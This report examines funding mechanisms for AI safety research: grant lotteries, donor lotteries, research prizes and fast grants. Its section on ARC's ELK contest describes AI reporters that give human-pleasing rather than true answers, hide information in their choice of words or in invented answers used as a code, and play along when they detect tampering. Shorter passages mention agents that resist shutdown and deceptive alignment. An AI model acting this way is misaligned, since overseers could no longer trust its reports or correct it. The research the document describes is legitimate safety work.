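No AI safety funder seems to have used partial randomization. Barnett's list of organizations that had used lotteries by March 2025 includes more than a dozen funders, but none in AI safety. The closest example in the field is the Future Fund, which assigned would-be regrantors to different roles partly at random. All of the evidence from these trials is therefore indirect. It comes mostly from national funders that draw applicants from whole disciplines, whereas many applicants to AI safety funds already know the people judging them.

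A draw is also useless to a funder that can afford every proposal it wants to fund. HRC is allowed to use one in two other schemes but has had enough money not to need it. Some AI safety funders may be in the same position if their budgets grow as fast as Manifund expects. A heavily oversubscribed open call, such as the Alignment Project's, would be a better place to try one.

### When AI writes the applications

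The argument for drawing lots is stronger when reviewers' scores contain less information. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, a 2026 preprint, examines scores for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships. About 20 percent of proposals used to fall below the 70 percent quality threshold, but now only about 5 percent do. The preprint links this change to the spread of language models, which can make any proposal read well regardless of the quality of the research. When nearly everyone scores highly, tiny differences decide who wins, and the preprint argues that an open lottery would be better than this hidden one.

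The fall coincided with the spread of AI, but that doesn't prove AI caused it. Applicants may also have had better coaching, or reviewers may have become more generous. If the preprint is right, the problem affects the screen as much as the ranking. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals describe weak research and the screen catches only five of them. The draw would then include 15 weak proposals among 95, and on average about 16 percent of the grants would go to them.

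Score compression is a good reason to stop ranking polished proposals, but a draw won't restore the information the scores have lost. The funder needs evidence that is harder to fake, such as a short interview, a small experiment or working code. But each of these also works against diversity. Interviews favor people who are comfortable with the panel, and experiments favor people who already have some time and money. The short anonymous applications HRC uses protect unknown researchers best, but they are also the easiest to write with AI.

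When proposals are easy to write, applicants can also improve their odds in a draw by submitting more of them. Someone with five versions of a project that pass the screen has a better chance than someone with one. A funder should limit entries per person or team and check for near-duplicates before the draw.

### Drawing lots for who decides

Donor lotteries address a different problem, which is that a donor with $5,000 to give can't justify weeks of research and will probably choose a familiar charity. In a lottery, the same donor will probably direct nothing but has a small chance of directing a much larger sum.

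*Donor lottery details* sets out the terms of the first donor lottery in the effective altruism community, held in January 2017. Eighteen people contributed a total of $45,650, in amounts from $100 to $5,050. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, held the prize in his donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose owner recommends where the money goes. Each participant received a range of numbers proportional to their contribution, and the winner was the one whose range matched a public random number from a US government agency.

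A donor who contributes s to a pool of size T has a chance of s/T of directing T, so the expected amount is

(s / T) × T = s.

Someone who put in $5,000 had an 11 percent chance of directing $45,650, and someone who put in $500 had a 1.1 percent chance. On average, each would direct as much money as they put in, so joining didn't change their expected influence.

The lottery saves research time. If each of the 18 donors would have spent five hours choosing a charity alone, the group would have spent 90 hours, or one hour for every $507. If the winner spends 40 hours instead, the group spends one hour for every $1,141, less than half as much effort per dollar. But the winner's decision gets eight times as much attention as any of the 18 separate decisions would have had. In expectation, a donor with $500 in the pool spends 26 minutes on research instead of five hours.

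The organizer can also fix the size of the prize in advance. According to comments on *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery*, a guarantor takes any tickets left over in the last block. If donors fill only half of a $100,000 block, there is a 50 percent chance that one of them wins. If one does, the guarantor adds the missing $50,000. Otherwise, the guarantor directs the money. This way, a donor's chances don't depend on how many other people join.

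A donor lottery leaves one person to decide where the whole pool goes, which is awkward for a funder who cares about variety. The first pool had 18 donors, equivalent to about 12 deciders given the sizes of their contributions, and the draw reduced that to one. This is a loss if the 18 would each have chosen differently. But if most of them would have given to the same few well-known charities, one person with time to search could easily find something more unusual.

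### Where the winners gave

Tim Telleen-Lawton put $5,050 into the first lottery and won. With a smaller sum, he would have spent a couple of hours considering organizations he knew, but the larger sum led him to look for projects that needed the money. He gave roughly half to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism to hire its first full-time employee. He had met its leaders while teaching at workshops they hosted near Prague, and thought they were less well connected to funders than other people of similar ability. He gave the rest to a group that forecast the spread of Covid-19.

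Neither grant paid for AI safety research, but the Czech group later helped organize a summer school on AI alignment and an AI safety research program. This is probably the best example of a donor lottery sending money somewhere new for the field, though AI safety was only part of the group's work.

In *2017 donor lottery report*, Gleave (2018), the next winner, explains how he chose his grants. He wrote it for other donors because several of the organizations he supported still needed money. One grant went to ALLFED, which works on how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

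The lottery drawn in January 2019 was much larger, at $500,000. Its winner, a trader in Hong Kong, had expected to support work on the long-term future. He changed his mind because that area already had large donors who knew it better, and because he found it hard to judge organizations in California and London from so far away. He gave $165,000 to groups promoting alternatives to meat. *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 2* covers another $201,400 for work on Covid-19, which brought the total to $366,400 by December 2020, none of it for AI safety. When he asked for further proposals, AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, requested $30,000 to $60,000.

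A general donor lottery is an unreliable way to bring outside judgment into AI safety, because an outsider who wins has good reason to avoid a field where they have no advantage over the existing funders. The people who could judge the field well mostly belong to its networks already. The 18 entrants in 2017 included Ajeya Cotra, Rohin Shah, Helen Toner and Jacob Steinhardt, all now well known for their work on AI safety or policy. A lottery limited to AI safety would keep the money in the field, but it would also need to recruit entrants from elsewhere to bring in different judgment.

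Winners can also be slow to give the money away. Telleen-Lawton took a little over three years to distribute all of it, and the 2019 winner still had $133,600 left after almost two years. Both later thought they should have advertised for proposals much sooner. An organizer could ask each winner to publish a short call for proposals within a month and to put any money left after two years into the next lottery.

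A commenter on the 2017 lottery asked whether a winner has to explain the decision. Reports like Gleave's help other donors, but winners who expect to write one may choose grants that are easy to defend in public. They would then lose one of their main advantages over a foundation. Reports should therefore be optional, perhaps with a short public record of the recipients and amounts.

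## Prizes: the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest and its successors

A funder loses its money if a grantee's project fails, whether a panel or a lottery chose the grantee. A prize pays only for finished work, so the entrant bears that risk instead and may go unpaid. The funder also doesn't have to predict who will succeed, so someone with no track record or contacts can win.

In *AI safety prizes*, OscarD (2026) argues that prizes work best when the winner is hard to predict, a valid solution is easy to recognize, and publicity attracts more effort than the money would by itself. In AI safety, the winner is clearly hard to predict, but a valid solution is often not easy to recognize. OscarD doubts that anyone could describe a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize.

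A prize organizer has to decide how precisely to define the problem. If a computer program can score the entries, judging takes little work and depends less on the judges' tastes, but entrants may find ways to score well without producing what the organizer wanted. A looser definition allows more kinds of ideas, but makes the choice of judges as important as it is on a grant panel.

The organizer also has to decide whether to pay for partial progress. A single large prize for a complete solution suits people who can afford to win nothing. Smaller prizes for partial results reduce that risk, and the organizer can require winners to publish what they found. Otherwise, teams have a reason to keep early results and failures secret, so several may waste time on the same dead end.

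### A diamond that may not be there

ARC's 2022 contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting an AI system to report its knowledge truthfully when people can't check it. The standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the start of a video from the vault's camera and predicts what will happen next. Its reporter uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

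People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, the direct translator, says what the predictor knows. The other, the human simulator, says what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a picture of it, the direct translator says that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator says that it is still there. Asking the system whether it is honest doesn't help. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that a system that says what people are likely to believe will answer yes.

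Entrants had to propose a way of training the reporter that would produce the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then tried to describe a possible world, however unlikely, in which the method would fail, because it wanted a method that works in the worst case. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features of such worlds that had made earlier proposals fail. For example, the predictor might compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. A new proposal had to work despite all nine features, or show that some of them were impossible.

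A proposal won at least $5,000 if ARC needed a new counterexample to break it. A proposal ARC hadn't already considered could win $50,000 if ARC found it promising enough or needed a new idea to break it. ARC also offered amounts in between, including for new counterexamples and clarifications of the problem. It gave four people a total of $11,000 for ideas they had proposed before the contest.

Some rules made it easier for newcomers to enter. People could email a rough outline, and ARC would tell them, if it had time, whether it was likely to qualify. ARC also invited "dumb" questions and said that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

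Other rules probably put people off. ARC first planned to evaluate entries until the end of January and said it might stop earlier. One potential entrant said he was hesitant because he had other commitments and could lose weeks of work if the contest closed early. ARC later set a deadline of February 15. ARC could also publish a common idea with a counterexample, which later entrants had to overcome. This saved people from repeating failed ideas, but also meant the standard could rise during the contest.

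### What ARC paid for

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first judged the proposals it had received by January 14. According to its post *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, it received 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, although the post names only seven. Sam Marks received $20,000. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned another $15,000, but he was on ARC's board and couldn't accept it.

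The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No one won $50,000, and the average prize, excluding honorable mentions, was about $7,800.

The results post sorts most of the proposals by strategy and names the people whose entries met the standard for a prize.

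| Strategy | Named entries | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that are useful to a second AI | 16 | The reporter hides information in details that people can't check |
| Penalize the reporter for using too many parts of the predictor | 6 | Working out what people will believe may take fewer parts than working out the truth |
| Train a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors | 3 | A predictor may switch to a completely different way of representing the world |
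| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | 2 | The compression may keep what people would believe and discard the truth |
| Penalize large changes in the answers when the world has changed only a little | 1 | Small changes inside the predictor may stand for large changes in the world |
| Use the answers to alter the predictor's state, then check the consequences | 1 | The reporter may detect the alteration and play along |

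Two of these 29 entries are from Karnofsky. More than half of the 29 used the first strategy, so the effective number of strategies is only about 2.7.

The first strategy also shows how bets can fail together. A second AI tries to do something difficult, such as guess the predictor's internal state, using only the reporter's answers. True answers should help it more than answers that repeat what people believe. But a dishonest reporter could pass information to the second AI through its choice of words. ARC gave only honorable mentions to proposals with this weakness. The 16 named entries had ways around it, such as limiting the choice of words or checking that the answers were consistent. ARC then defeated all of these proposals with one counterexample, in which the reporter makes up answers to questions people cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and uses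 those answers as a code.

Marks submitted the only named entry for the fifth strategy. He imagined a thief who puts up a fake picture a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator would suddenly change its answer at that point, even though the theft had barely changed, so a penalty for sudden changes might expose the simulator. ARC also defeated this proposal, but with a different counterexample.

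### How much the contest widened

Before the contest, ARC thought it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies and that many people could contribute. Afterwards, it reported that several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples new to it, but that most explored approaches it had already considered, and said it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be."

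ARC didn't say how many of the 32 winning ideas were new, and it didn't award prizes only for originality. It gave no $50,000 prize, which suggests that there were no major new ideas, but ARC might have found an idea new and still not promising enough.

Some convergence was predictable because all the entrants worked from the same report, with the same diamond example and the same list of counterexamples. ARC also told them that better training data probably wouldn't be enough and that it was most interested in methods that used the model's internal structure. That was useful advice if ARC was right, but it discouraged entries that rejected this premise.

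The contest brought many people to a single problem that one group had chosen. ARC didn't obviously change direction as a result. The next paper on its blog was about formalizing the presumption of independence. ARC called this work central to its approach to ELK, but it wasn't one of the six strategies in the table.

The contest has a stronger case as a way to find and train people, though this benefit is still hard to measure. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000 in the first round, later joined ARC and is co-organizing its 2026 contest. Thane Ruthenis won a prize in another alignment contest the following year. Marks went on to do alignment research at Anthropic.

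The contest deserves little credit for some of the others. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, who entered together, were already safety researchers at DeepMind, and Hilton was already working at OpenAI. A better test would be to compare how many narrow winners and narrow losers were working on alignment two years later. There doesn't seem to be a public study of this kind for any AI safety contest.

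Prizes can also fail to credit people who helped the winner. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, someone who had received money for an earlier idea said he would have been half as likely to think of that idea without a comment by Scott Viteri. He proposed giving Viteri 25 percent of the prize, based on the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri adds nothing if he joins first, because his comment was worth nothing without the winner, and half the value if he joins second, so his average is a quarter. The winner believed that ARC had made the transfer. Few winners are this scrupulous, so an organizer could ask entrants to name people who helped them and set aside part of each prize for those people.

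### Contests with looser questions

The AI Alignment Awards of 2023 set two problems. One was goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that resembles the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The other was corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. According to *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, the contest had no prerequisites, and entrants could win by defining the problems more concretely, without solving them. The organizers were unsure how useful the contest would be.

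The AI Alignment Awards received 118 entries and gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*. The largest went to Elliott Thornley, who proved two theorems about why it is hard to build a useful agent that neither resists nor tries to cause its own shutdown. To avoid this difficulty, he proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier or later. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for showing that two desirable conditions on such agents contradict each other.

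The judges' comments show that they didn't give prizes only to ideas they thought would work. John Wentworth called Ruthenis's proposal not "particularly promising" but praised Ruthenis's grasp of the problem. He said an idea in Paul de Font-Reaulx's winning entry was new to him but had little technical development. A third prize went to a team studying how to generate tests of language models automatically, which is quite far from the usual theoretical work on corrigibility.

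When the organizers announced the panel, a commenter objected that its four judges had published very little at the main machine learning conferences. Another associated two of them with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and wondered what would happen to entries based on other views. The organizers agreed that a diverse panel was preferable but said they hadn't designed the contest to attract established researchers. The prizes that followed were more varied than the second commenter might have expected, but it's impossible to tell from one contest how much the panel's views affected them.

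Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest paid people to challenge the organization's assumptions about when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Six of the 135 entries shared $225,000, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The contest accepted work first published as early as September 2022, about six months before it formally opened, so some of the money could go to work already done.

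One winning essay argued that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another argued that deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, is less than 1 percent likely by default. If either is right, some of the field's research is worth less than it seems. Of the contests described here, this one comes closest to a direct search for a funder's shared premises.

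Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views to be work from outside the contest, a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters debated existential risks. It gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 for that tournament. In Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the organization warned that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners, and said it didn't want researchers to treat the winning topics as its favorites. The announcement doesn't mention any grants that changed because of the essays. A funder could make such a contest more useful by reporting, a year later, which of its decisions the entries had affected.

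### Contests with a score, or with no announced question

ARC's next contest had a much more precisely defined task. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* described its earlier prizes as "either more pedagogical or less central" to its agenda. The 2026 contest asks for an algorithm that takes the weights of a small, randomly generated neural network and estimates the network's average output. The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. ARC hopes for methods that estimate more accurately by analyzing the weights, because running an advanced AI system many times might not reveal rare dangerous behavior.

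AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, designed the original score so that lower is better:

score = error × max(0.5, compute used / compute allowed)

An algorithm that uses 60 percent of its compute budget has its error multiplied by 0.6. Using less than half the budget brings no further reward, so an inaccurate method can't win just by using very little compute. The organizers test the final entries on new networks, which prevents people from tuning an algorithm to known ones.

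The score favored methods that ARC's own judges might not have looked for. ARC expects the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely, but AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* says the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organizers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to help some of the other methods compete. They also banned computation that their meter can't count. Both changes are reasonable given what ARC wants to learn, but they show that even an objective contest depends on what the organizer chooses to measure.

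The score gave participants little reason to explain their methods. *A technique census of Phase 1*, written after the first phase, cites a participant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than his own, nearly all of them undocumented. The census argues that contribution prizes, unlike score prizes, reward publishing. ARC had set aside $10,000 of the first phase's $50,000 and $20,000 of the second phase's $100,000 for the best algorithmic idea. However, ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* leave that award to ARC's discretion and say that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, so the prize that encourages openness also reintroduces ARC's preferences. AIcrowd set the second phase's deadline for October 17, 2026, with winners to be announced on November 15.

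An organizer can also give prizes without announcing a question first. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes how Harms's fund gave $27,000 in July 2026 and another $48,000 in September to about two dozen researchers. He focused on recent work and deliberately passed over well-known people who no longer needed the recognition. This helps less established researchers, but only those who have already found a way to do the work. One person also chose all the winners. The awards can encourage more varied research only if people expect them to continue and believe that unusual work can win. Harms hopes to make them regular and predictable for this reason, and planned to give more than $60,000 in December.

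### Whether more entrants help

A contest that draws ten times as many people doesn't necessarily get ten times as much work. In a standard economic model, one prize goes to one winner, and each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's total effort. If a prize is worth V and there are n identical entrants, each puts in effort worth

V(n − 1) / n².

With a $50,000 prize, each entrant would put in $12,500 of effort if there were two entrants, $4,500 if there were ten, and about $250 if there were 200. Total effort rises from $25,000 with two entrants to almost $50,000 with 200, but each of the 200 does only a few hours of work, which may be enough for a clever idea but not for a serious experiment.

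Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, argue that a large crowd can still be worthwhile because more people produce more diverse solutions and the organizer benefits mainly from the best one. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested this with data on 9,661 software contests. They found that more competitors reduced everyone's incentive to work hard but raised the chance that someone would find an exceptional solution. The loss of effort mattered more for problems with little uncertainty, but for highly uncertain problems it was smaller and the gain from extra attempts outweighed it.

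ELK was an extremely uncertain problem, so these results favor an open contest. But they come from software contests, where there are working programs to compare, and many attempts at an alignment problem may be variations on the same idea. Suppose each of 20 entries has an independent 1 percent chance of being exceptional. The chance of getting at least one exceptional entry is then 18 percent. With 200 entries, each with a 0.2 percent chance because entrants put in less effort, it rises to 33 percent. But if those 200 entries contain only 20 different ideas, each with a 0.2 percent chance, it falls to 4 percent.

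An organizer who wants variety should therefore reward differences between entries as well as their quality. The organizer could pay the best entry under each of several strategies, or reserve a prize for the best proposal that rejects a premise in the problem statement. The organizer could also withhold their own list of promising approaches until after a first round, since entrants who haven't seen it may be less likely to copy it.

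In the ELK contest, every proposal that cleared the bar could win at least $5,000, so one person's success didn't directly reduce another's chances. This avoided some of the effort problem but made the budget uncertain. If all 197 proposals had cleared the bar, ARC's minimum payments would have been $985,000, more than three times what it spent.

### Who can afford to enter

The most common objection to prizes is that they favor people who can work without pay. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, provides some evidence. Its first round was a success by the organizers' standards. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported more than 40 entries in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* and raised the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000. But after several rounds, a commenter could find no winner with a full-time job outside alignment; the winners either already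 worked on alignment or had financial support that gave them time. One winner replied that he had developed his entry alongside coursework and unrelated research, but that it had still taken 5 to 10 hours a week for a few months.

Small prizes and short entries reduce this problem. Karnofsky, who had little formal technical education but had discussed AI safety for years, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the ELK problem and his proposals. The $15,000 he couldn't accept would have paid him at least $500 an hour. The average payment per entry was far lower, so most entrants couldn't expect to earn that much.

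| Contest | Entries | Main prizes | Total paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | under $375 |
| ELK contest | 197 | 32 | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 7 | about $66,000 | about $560 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | $1,667 |

If the average ELK proposal took 20 to 30 hours, the contest paid an average of roughly $46 to $70 an hour, but only 28 percent of proposals received any money. The Worldviews Contest paid a little more per entry, but only about 4 percent of entries won anything. The ELK contest was therefore the better choice for someone who can't afford to work for nothing.

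Prizes face barriers other than money. The AI Alignment Prize had 40 entries in its first round, then 37, 12 and 10, a decline its organizers blamed on a lack of prestige and the time the prize took to run. In a comment on OscarD's post, Manifund's Austin Chen argues that people who like prizes underestimate the work of finding entrants and giving them quick feedback, and overestimate the importance of a large sum. Organizers who want unfamiliar ideas probably have to approach people in other fields directly, because an announcement on an alignment research forum will mostly attract its existing readers.

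Partial prizes help less with research that needs months of experiments or expensive computing, because short entries are better suited to theoretical ideas. OscarD suggests combining prizes with upfront funding. For instance, a contest could ask for one-page outlines, pay the 30 most promising entrants $2,000 each to develop them, and keep $90,000 for final prizes. That would cost $150,000 and give people without savings a better chance. But the organizer would have to choose the 30 by judging unfinished work, which prizes were supposed to avoid. Drawing lots for some of those places and letting everyone else compete without the payment would reduce this problem.

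## Fast grants: deciding in days or weeks

People who can't afford to work for months in the hope of winning a prize often can't wait months for a grant either. Fast grants help with both problems because decisions are quick and the money usually comes before the work. The grants tend to be small, so funders can try unusual ideas without risking much. But reviewers in a hurry may choose people they already know.

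### The Covid-19 Fast Grants

The name "fast grants" comes from a fund for Covid-19 research. Fortune (2023) traces the fund to a five-minute call in March 2020 between Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen. Both worried that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest source of US science grants, was moving too slowly. According to *QUICK GRANTS FOR SCIENTISTS*, NIH officially advised applicants to start planning nine months before a grant deadline.

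Collison and Cowen launched Fast Grants about ten days after they had the idea. Applicants could ask for $10,000 to $500,000, and reviewers had 48 hours to decide, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. The work had to be potentially useful within six months, and recipients had to post their results as preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. Otherwise, they could spend the money as they liked.

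The organizers of Fast Grants expected a few hundred applications at most, but RealKM (2021) reports that 4,000 serious ones arrived within a week. Eight days after the announcement, the fund had made 40 awards worth about $7 million and turned down nearly 4,000 applicants, according to Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants, a project of Emergent Ventures against Covid-19, status update* (2020). At 15 minutes each, reading 4,000 applications would take 1,000 hours, or eight full working days for about 16 people. During 2020, the fund raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants.

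Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports the founders' later survey of recipients, in which 64 percent said the work would not have happened without the grant and 32 percent said it had sped up their work by "a few months." One recipient was SalivaDirect, a spit test from Yale, which couldn't get timely money from Yale's School of Public Health. Recipients have reason to overstate a grant's importance when the funder asks, and the survey left out everyone the fund had rejected. Some of those people may have done their projects anyway, which would suggest that some recipients could have too. Still, even if only half of the 64 percent were right, about a third of the grants funded work that would not otherwise have happened.

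The evidence that the fund reached unfamiliar people is much weaker. The first winners came from MIT, Harvard, Stanford, Yale, Oxford and similar places, which isn't surprising, since only heads of academic research groups already working on Covid-19 could apply. The fund mostly helped established scientists do more work sooner. This made sense in a pandemic, but a funder who copies both the 48-hour decision and the eligibility rule is unlikely to get a wider portfolio.

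### Why speed can work in both directions

A long application takes a fixed amount of work, which is hardest on outsiders. A university researcher may have a grants office, a salary while waiting, and old proposals to reuse, but an independent researcher has none of these. A short form and a quick answer let independent researchers apply between jobs or alongside one.

Small grants also let a funder try more ideas. Suppose $500,000 pays for either one large project or 50 trials at $10,000 each, and one odd idea in 25 deserves more money. If the ideas are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 deserves it is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87 percent. If a trial reveals a good idea only half the time, the chance of finding one falls to 64 percent. Some ideas can't be tested for $10,000, and a faster decision doesn't help them.

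A reviewer with no prejudice can still end up rejecting every stranger. Imagine that 30 percent of applicants are good, and a reviewer funds anyone who seems at least 50 percent likely to be good. The reviewer already knows which acquaintances are good and funds those. For strangers, the reviewer has only a short form, which reads well for 80 percent of the good applicants and 40 percent of the weak ones. A stranger whose form reads well is then good with probability

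(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 46 percent,

so the reviewer turns down all of them, including the good ones. Now add a half-hour call, which goes well for 80 percent of the good applicants and 20 percent of the weak ones, whatever their forms were like. A stranger who does well on both is 77 percent likely to be good, and the reviewer can fund 64 percent of the good strangers. A few extra hours a week could make a big difference here.

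Limited reviewing time has also restricted which researchers and ideas get funded at programs that don't promise quick decisions. FAR.AI, a safety research organization with a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy for regranting, explained in *Grantmaking* that it could consider only researchers nominated by trusted experts, because it had limited capacity to evaluate others. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a general grant program that funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. In *ACX Grants Results 2025*, the organizer says that some good ideas lost because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable funding them.

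### Running a program

A fifteen-minute application form is long enough to describe a plan, a budget and some evidence of ability, but often too short for an unfamiliar idea, because the applicant has to explain the premise before the plan makes sense. OpenAI advised applicants for its Superalignment grants to keep the main application short and attach or link to anything longer, which is a sensible compromise. A funder looking for variety could also ask which common assumption the project rejects.

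The size cap limits how much money a bad grant can waste, but it also excludes people who need a larger sum to do anything useful. A compute bill may be $500, while leaving a job for six months may take $30,000. One program can fund both if it checks the larger requests more carefully.

One reviewer is usually enough to approve a small grant. Manifund's regrantors and SFF's speculators are fast because each can act alone. Rejections need more care if the aim is variety. A second person could look at every application from someone the first reviewer doesn't know, and either of them could approve it. If each reviewer recognizes half of the good applications in this group, and their mistakes are independent, together they would find 75 percent instead of 50.

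Before paying, the funder has to check the applicant's identity, compliance with sanctions rules, and whether the purpose is legal. It can mostly assess the quality of the research afterwards, because a failed $5,000 grant costs less than a week of investigation. If the funder reimburses expenses instead of paying upfront, a grantee without savings may have to borrow money to accept the grant.

Renewing grants quickly is harder. If five of the 50 trials in the example deserve $100,000 each, the follow-on funding costs as much as all the trials did. A program that hasn't reserved this money, or arranged for someone else to provide it, will have to send its best projects to the large funders whose judgment it was trying to supplement. Programs should also tell grantees that a clear negative result can earn a second grant. Otherwise, grantees have a reason to choose projects that are sure to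 produce positive results.

### Hours per dollar

Fast grants save time per application but not necessarily per dollar. The table compares a $10,000 fast grant with a $500,000 full proposal, using assumed hours and success rates.

| | $10,000 fast grant | $500,000 full proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's hours per application | 2 | 120 |
| Reviewers' hours per application | 1 | 30 |
| Applications per award | 5 | 5 |
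| Applicants' hours per $10,000 awarded | 10 | 12 |
| Reviewers' hours per $10,000 awarded | **5** | **3** |

Applicants spend slightly less time per dollar on fast grants, but reviewers spend two-thirds more. To give away $500,000, reviewers in the fast program read 250 applications, which takes 250 hours, while reviewers in the full program read five, which takes 150 hours. To match the full program's 150 hours, reviewers could spend no more than 36 minutes on each fast application.

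The time spent per dollar awarded depends heavily on the success rate. If only one fast application in 50 succeeds, applicants spend 100 hours and reviewers 50 for every $10,000 awarded. A short form tends to attract more applications, so a popular fast program can waste more of its applicants' time in total than a slow one. The program could reduce this waste by publishing its success rate and closing temporarily when it has too many applications to read.

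The main advantage for an outsider is that the loss is small. A rejected applicant loses two hours instead of 120.

### Fast grants for AI safety

Three AI safety programs have used versions of the method, with very different grant sizes.

| Program | Grant size | Applications | Awards | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $100,000 to $2 million | 2,700 | 50 | Within four weeks of closing (promised) |
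| BlueDot's Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | No figure | 1,362 | About 5 days (reported average) |
| grantmaking.ai | $5,000 to $50,000 | No figure | No figure | 15 days after the priority deadline (planned) |

OpenAI announced its *Superalignment Fast Grants* in 2023 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The program offered $10 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals for work on the safety of superhuman AI. Graduate students could apply for one-year fellowships of $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. OpenAI said it was actively looking for people who had never worked on alignment.

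It was more specific about topics, although it left the list open. Its areas of particular interest were interpretability, scalable oversight (using AI to help people check other AI systems) and weak-to-strong generalization (whether a strong model can learn the right behavior from a weaker supervisor).

The University of Virginia reports 50 awards and 2,700 proposals. If OpenAI spent the full $10 million, the average award was $200,000. If each proposal took ten hours, applicants spent 27,000 hours, or 27 hours for every $10,000 awarded. That is more than twice the figure for the full proposal in the example, so although the program was fast for winners, it took a lot of time from applicants as a group.

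OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a list of awards by topic, but a few recipients have described theirs. Yu Meng, at the University of Virginia, received $200,000 to study training on incomplete or ambiguous data and to compare human-made data with AI-made data. *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (University of Oxford, 2024) describes a team's grant for interpretability, based on a doctoral student's research plan. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also acknowledges a Superalignment grant to one of its authors, though the grant may have paid for other work. The Virginia and Oxford projects are close to the topics OpenAI had advertised. But they are only 2 of 50 awards, and universities are more likely than independent researchers to issue press releases, so the other awards could be quite different.

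Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024 and moved its work into other research groups. In at least two cases, the grants continued after the team dissolved. The University of Virginia announced Meng's award in September, in *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024), and Oxford announced its own in November.

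But OpenAI had also promised grantees a shared Slack workspace, planned office hours with its researchers, and hoped to continue the fellowship if the first year went well. There doesn't seem to be a public record of how much of this survived, or of a second round. People new to alignment probably needed this support more than established laboratories did, because they had fewer other sources of help when the grant ended.

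OpenAI later supported outside researchers in other ways. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* describes a 2026 pilot that closed applications on May 3 and promised answers by July 25, almost 12 weeks later. OpenAI also gave about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, arguing that outside work, including "uncorrelated" research, would be especially important if current methods failed to scale as expected. The Superalignment grants could also have supported such work, but without a list of the awards, outsiders can't tell whether they did.

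### BlueDot's small grants

BlueDot Impact's program began with small grants to people in its own courses. At first, it reimbursed project expenses and normally didn't pay for anyone's time. The first 77 grants totaled just over $50,000, or about $650 each. Most of that money went to computing and access to commercial models, which people used to test models, train small ones or repeat published safety research.

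These grants let new people do research but probably didn't start many new lines of research. Repeating a published experiment is useful because it can expose a shared mistake, but the topic stays the same. BlueDot Impact says that some of its most valuable early grants fit none of these categories, and that it sometimes approached people and suggested they apply. It then raised the cap to $10,000 and may call applicants who ask for more than $5,000. The calls might do more good if BlueDot also called applicants it doesn't know who ask for less.

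The current terms in BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* are much better for outsiders. The cap is $20,000, the form takes about 15 minutes, and the money can cover time and living costs. BlueDot pays a lump sum after the necessary checks and asks for a short report within 60 days of the project's end. The 1,362 grants total $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200.

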